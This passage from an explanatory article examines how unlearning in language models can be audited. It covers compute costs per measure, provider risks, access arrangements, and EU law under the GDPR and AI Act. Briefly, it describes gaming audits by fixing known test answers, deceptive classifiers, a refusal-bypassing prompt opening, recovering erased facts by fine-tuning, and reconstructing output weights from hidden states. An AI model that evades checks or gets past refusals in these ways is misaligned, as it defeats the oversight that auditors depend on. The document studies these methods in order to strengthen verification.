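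Keeping the original model takes little more than disk space, about 16 GB for 8 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. But the original still contains the data the provider promised to erase. Storing personal data counts as processing it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, so a provider that keeps the original for audits needs a legal ground for holding that data.

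The checker also needs the forget set, or at least questions about it. A woman checking her own phone number already has this information, but an auditor checking a thousand requests has to hold a list of who asked for deletion and what they wanted deleted. That list may be more sensitive than anything in the model.

### Seconds per fact

Lee, Kim and Jo timed their measures on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. The table gives the seconds needed to score one unlearned Llama model of each size on TOFU's 400 forget-set questions. The last row is calculated from their figures for text scores.

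| Measure | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership scores | 8.5 | 16.4 | 31.4 |
| Memorisation scores, including truth ratio and extraction strength | 28.0 | 54.7 | 106.4 |
| Text scores (ROUGE) | 19.7 | 59.1 | 160.0 |
| Logit lens | 6.9 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| CKA | 2.4 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Activation patching | 19.1 | 78.4 | 184.1 |
| Fisher information | 25.8 | 79.9 | 211.7 |
| 300 sampled replies per question | 2,000–3,000 | 5,900–8,900 | 16,000–24,000 |

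The text scores compare the model's reply with the reference answer and with a paraphrase of it. The test is then repeated with an opening meant to get around refusals. The first two comparisons can use the same reply, so each question took two or three replies, and the last row gives a range because it is unclear which.

Patching took about half a second per question on the 8B model. Sampling 300 replies, which can show that a leak rate is below about 1%, would take 40 to 60 seconds per question, or roughly 90 to 130 times as long. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 replies per question, or 18 to 28 days on the same card for the whole forget set. Reading probabilities takes much less computing time when looking for rare leaks, but a checker who is limited to text has to sample replies instead.

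This comparison somewhat overstates the time sampling takes, because a checker could process each prompt once and sample many continuations from it, and could stop after ten digits when looking for a phone number. It also understates the time for patching, because Lee and colleagues ran the retain-only half of the test once and reused the result for every unlearned model. Someone checking a single model has to run both halves, which roughly doubles the time, to about six minutes for the 8B model.

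Reading hidden states doesn't in itself take much compute. The logit lens took about as long as the membership scores at every size. Patching takes more compute because it needs a separate run for each layer, and Fisher information does because it needs gradients for every weight. Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap on image classifiers. Their verifier, RUV, reads representations without computing gradients. It took 4.37 seconds and 1,684 MB of memory, compared with 91.2 seconds and 2,528 MB for a gradient-based verifier.

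Commercial language models are much larger than any of these, but the computing for an internal check still costs very little compared with training one, so computing cost can't be the main reason providers refuse access.

### What the provider risks

According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses access and evidence in AI audits, stronger access brings an auditor closer to rebuilding the system from scratch. The provider may lose trade secrets that way, and Casper and colleagues add that a leaked model could harm the public if misused. Leaks are a greater concern with unlearning, because anyone who obtained the original model would have everything the provider had deleted, and anyone who obtained the unlearned one could try to recover the facts by fine-tuning.

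Withholding the weights doesn't remove the risk, because other values can reveal them. Suppose an interface for auditors returns both the final hidden state h and the full logits z for each token of a model the size of Llama-2-7B. The two are related by z = Wh. An auditor could collect 4,096 hidden states that are linearly independent, place them side by side as the columns of a matrix H, and do the same with their logits in a matrix Z. Then

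W = ZH⁻¹

which gives the whole output matrix, about 131 million weights, up to rounding errors. The text needed is only about 3,000 words long. Casper and colleagues warn about this kind of reconstruction in general terms, while noting that a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share. They suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else settles the dispute.

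The provider also has to build an interface for this access. Software that serves a model to customers doesn't need to save hidden states or to let outsiders overwrite them, as patching requires. Casper and colleagues describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

They also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how to a rival, because developers regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors. An auditor can sign the same confidentiality agreements as an employee.

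### The argument over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than outputs. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so output tests can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem, and Zhou and colleagues' deceptive image classifiers are a close example of this.

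Their case is strongest on fine-tuning. They point out that a few new examples can bring back dormant abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show. Relearning tests look for such abilities in unlearned models.

Another of their arguments is weaker when applied to unlearning. They suggest that if no classifier could predict a user's politics from a model's hidden states, this would be strong evidence that the model doesn't flatter users according to their politics. But auditors can try only some of the possible classifiers, so failing to find a forgotten fact with the probes they tried is weaker evidence that it was removed. Linear probes found little in RMU-treated models, for example, but other probes and a little retraining then recovered a good deal.

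They also argue for what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor checking a deletion can't learn from the weights how many training documents contained the fact, but would want to know, since a provider that removed one copy out of twenty has not carried out the request.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least output access. Output tests work the same way whatever is inside the model, so an auditor can put the same questions to several providers' models and compare the results. Anyone can repeat them. They also test the system that people actually use, whereas an internal test usually examines a copy supplied by the provider. The paper goes too far when it says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, because a provider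 that recognises an auditor's account can treat it differently.

Outsiders can run an output test with only an ordinary account. Lynch and colleagues needed no help from the people who had altered the Harry Potter model to show that it could still answer Harry Potter trivia. If they had needed the provider's cooperation, this unflattering result might never have appeared. Casper and colleagues recount that Google went further in 2021, while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act, and asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

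The two positions are compatible, and the evidence on unlearning supports parts of both. Patching did somewhat better than the best output measure in its developers' comparison, but hidden states added almost nothing when researchers tried to predict which individual facts would return after retraining. Being able to train the model and having a reference model matter more than seeing the hidden states, and access to the hidden states doesn't guarantee either.

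### Arrangements in between

A provider can give auditors what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets them run any procedure on the model, including internal tests, through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 was a limited commercial example. An outside auditor could use such a service to run a relearning test if it let them upload the retraining text and offered the unlearned model for training. The auditor would have to trust that the provider trained the right model and didn't screen the answers afterwards.

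Zhou and colleagues assume a narrower interface, a monitored environment that returns only the intermediate representations RUV uses. They state that they assume this environment is honest. If the provider operates it, the auditor has to trust the provider for every number.

An interface could return even less, such as a probe's accuracy or the average fall in log-probability after patching. The auditor could not then calculate W as shown above, and the results would reveal little about individual people. But the auditor could no longer repeat the analysis in another way. A fact can look erased in a logit lens summary but intact under patching, and an auditor who had received only the logit lens summary could not tell.

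The auditor can also send code to the provider. Casper and colleagues describe one version, a flexible query interface, in which the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, develops the test on them and submits it to run on the real ones. SVELA's teams submitted code in a similar way, but to organisers who, unlike a provider, had no stake in the result. The auditor has to trust that the provider runs the code unchanged on the right model, and that the mock model is similar enough to the real one for the test to work.

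Auditors can also use a secured computer on the provider's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditing offers other precedents, including confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and legal rules against conflicts of interest. An on-site auditor can change plans during the work, for example by trying a second method when the first gives an odd result. The auditor must still trust that the model on that computer is the one in public use.

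A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it is running. Using one could reduce the auditor's need to trust the provider's staff, but the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and would still need to know that the program used the right weights.

The cheapest arrangement for the provider is to run the tests itself and let an outsider repeat some of them. If the provider has falsified a share f of the results and the outsider repeats k of them chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false result is about

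1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the provider's results are falsified, an outsider who repeats 60 chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Repeating 60 questions of a patching test on an 8B model would take about half a minute once the baseline exists. Spot checks detect false results but not a badly chosen test, so the outsider should also have a say in which tests the provider runs.

All of these arrangements depend on the provider's consent unless a law requires them. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access when the law doesn't require it.

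### What the law lets people demand

In the EU, a person can ask an organisation to erase their personal data under Article 17 of the GDPR if one of its grounds applies, such as unlawful processing. The article gives no right to inspect a model's hidden states or to have someone else inspect them. A person who doubts that the organisation erased the data can complain to the national data protection authority. Under Article 58, the authority can demand the information it needs and gain access to the organisation's premises and equipment.

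The GDPR applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if, for everyone whose data went into it, the chance of extracting their data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the chance of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

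This standard resembles the second of the three meanings of "it forgot", that nobody can get the fact out, but it counts only reasonable efforts. It doesn't involve comparing the model with a retain-only model. Internal evidence is also relevant, because the EDPB wants the evaluation to consider direct access to the model and recognises that measures applied to outputs may not stop someone who has it. A filter in front of an openly published model would therefore be poor evidence of anonymity. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use.

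The EDPB treats a model's success against well-known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It lists kinds of attack to consider, including membership inference and the regurgitation of training data, and describes the list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. It sets no metric, number of prompts or pass mark.

The EDPB mentions unlearning only briefly, among measures that a developer may adopt to protect people's interests. The developer could let people report that a model repeats their data, with steps to reproduce the problem, and then assess unlearning techniques that might fix it. Elsewhere the EDPB mentions techniques that try to "remove or suppress" personal data, but it doesn't say when suppression would be enough.

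If an authority finds that a developer broke the law, it can impose a fine, temporarily restrict processing or order the erasure of unlawfully processed data. Where erasing only part of the dataset isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, if that would be proportionate. It may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. A developer facing the loss of a model has a strong reason to offer unlearning as the milder remedy, and the authority would then have to judge, without an agreed test, whether the unlearning had worked.

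The EU AI Act separately allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so to check whether a provider complies with the Act when the information already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the Commission's AI Office may discuss the provider's internal testing with the provider, according to the article's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

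Detailed rules followed in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows requests for access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during use. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

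In principle, this access is enough for nearly every internal method described so far. Patching modifies a model's state, and someone with the weights can run a relearning test. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help the Commission check whether the model it examines is the one in service. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging its access, which would keep the provider from learning which facts the examiners asked about. The experts must be independent of the provider, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols.

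The rules don't mention a model's pre-unlearning version, which patching and RUV both need, or a retain-only model. The Commission may request the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that are necessary for the evaluation, but it's unclear whether that covers the pre-unlearning version.

The purpose of the power limits the Commission more. It could examine unlearning if, for example, a provider relied on unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and the knowledge left in the model posed a systemic risk. The deletion of one person's phone number would be unlikely to qualify. Data protection authorities handle such cases.

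The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July. It made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains. If a company runs a chat service on its own model, the AI Office now oversees both under the AI Act. This makes it easier to compare the service with the checkpoint behind it, but doesn't change who enforces the GDPR.

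None of these texts specifies a test for unlearning, and no regulator elsewhere seems to have specified one. The thresholds used in research, such as a p-value of 0.05 on TOFU or a depth score of 0.77, have no legal standing. A provider can therefore choose its own test and report a pass, and an authority that disagrees has to argue from the facts of the case.

### Who can check what

The table shows what each kind of auditor can realistically get at the end of 2026, using the EU's rules for the two regulators.

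| Auditor | Access | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The person concerned | Text from the public service, the correct answer, and the right to request erasure and complain | Does the service still give my data, and roughly how often? |
| Outside researcher, closed model | Text, sometimes a few token probabilities or fine-tuning; more if the provider agrees | Do rewording, repeated sampling or retraining bring the facts out? |
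| Outside researcher, published weights | Outputs, internals and the ability to train; the original if its developer published it; a retain-only model mostly on benchmarks | Can someone read the facts from the hidden states, and do they return after retraining? |
| Data protection authority | The developer's records and tests, plus premises and equipment during an investigation | Could someone obtain a person's data by reasonable means, and is erasure or retraining necessary? |
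| European Commission | On request, weights, hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the model's state | Does a general-purpose model comply with the AI Act, and does remaining knowledge pose a systemic risk? |
| Developer | Everything, including the original model and training data; a retain-only model if it pays for one | All of the above, and whether the model matches one that never learned the facts |
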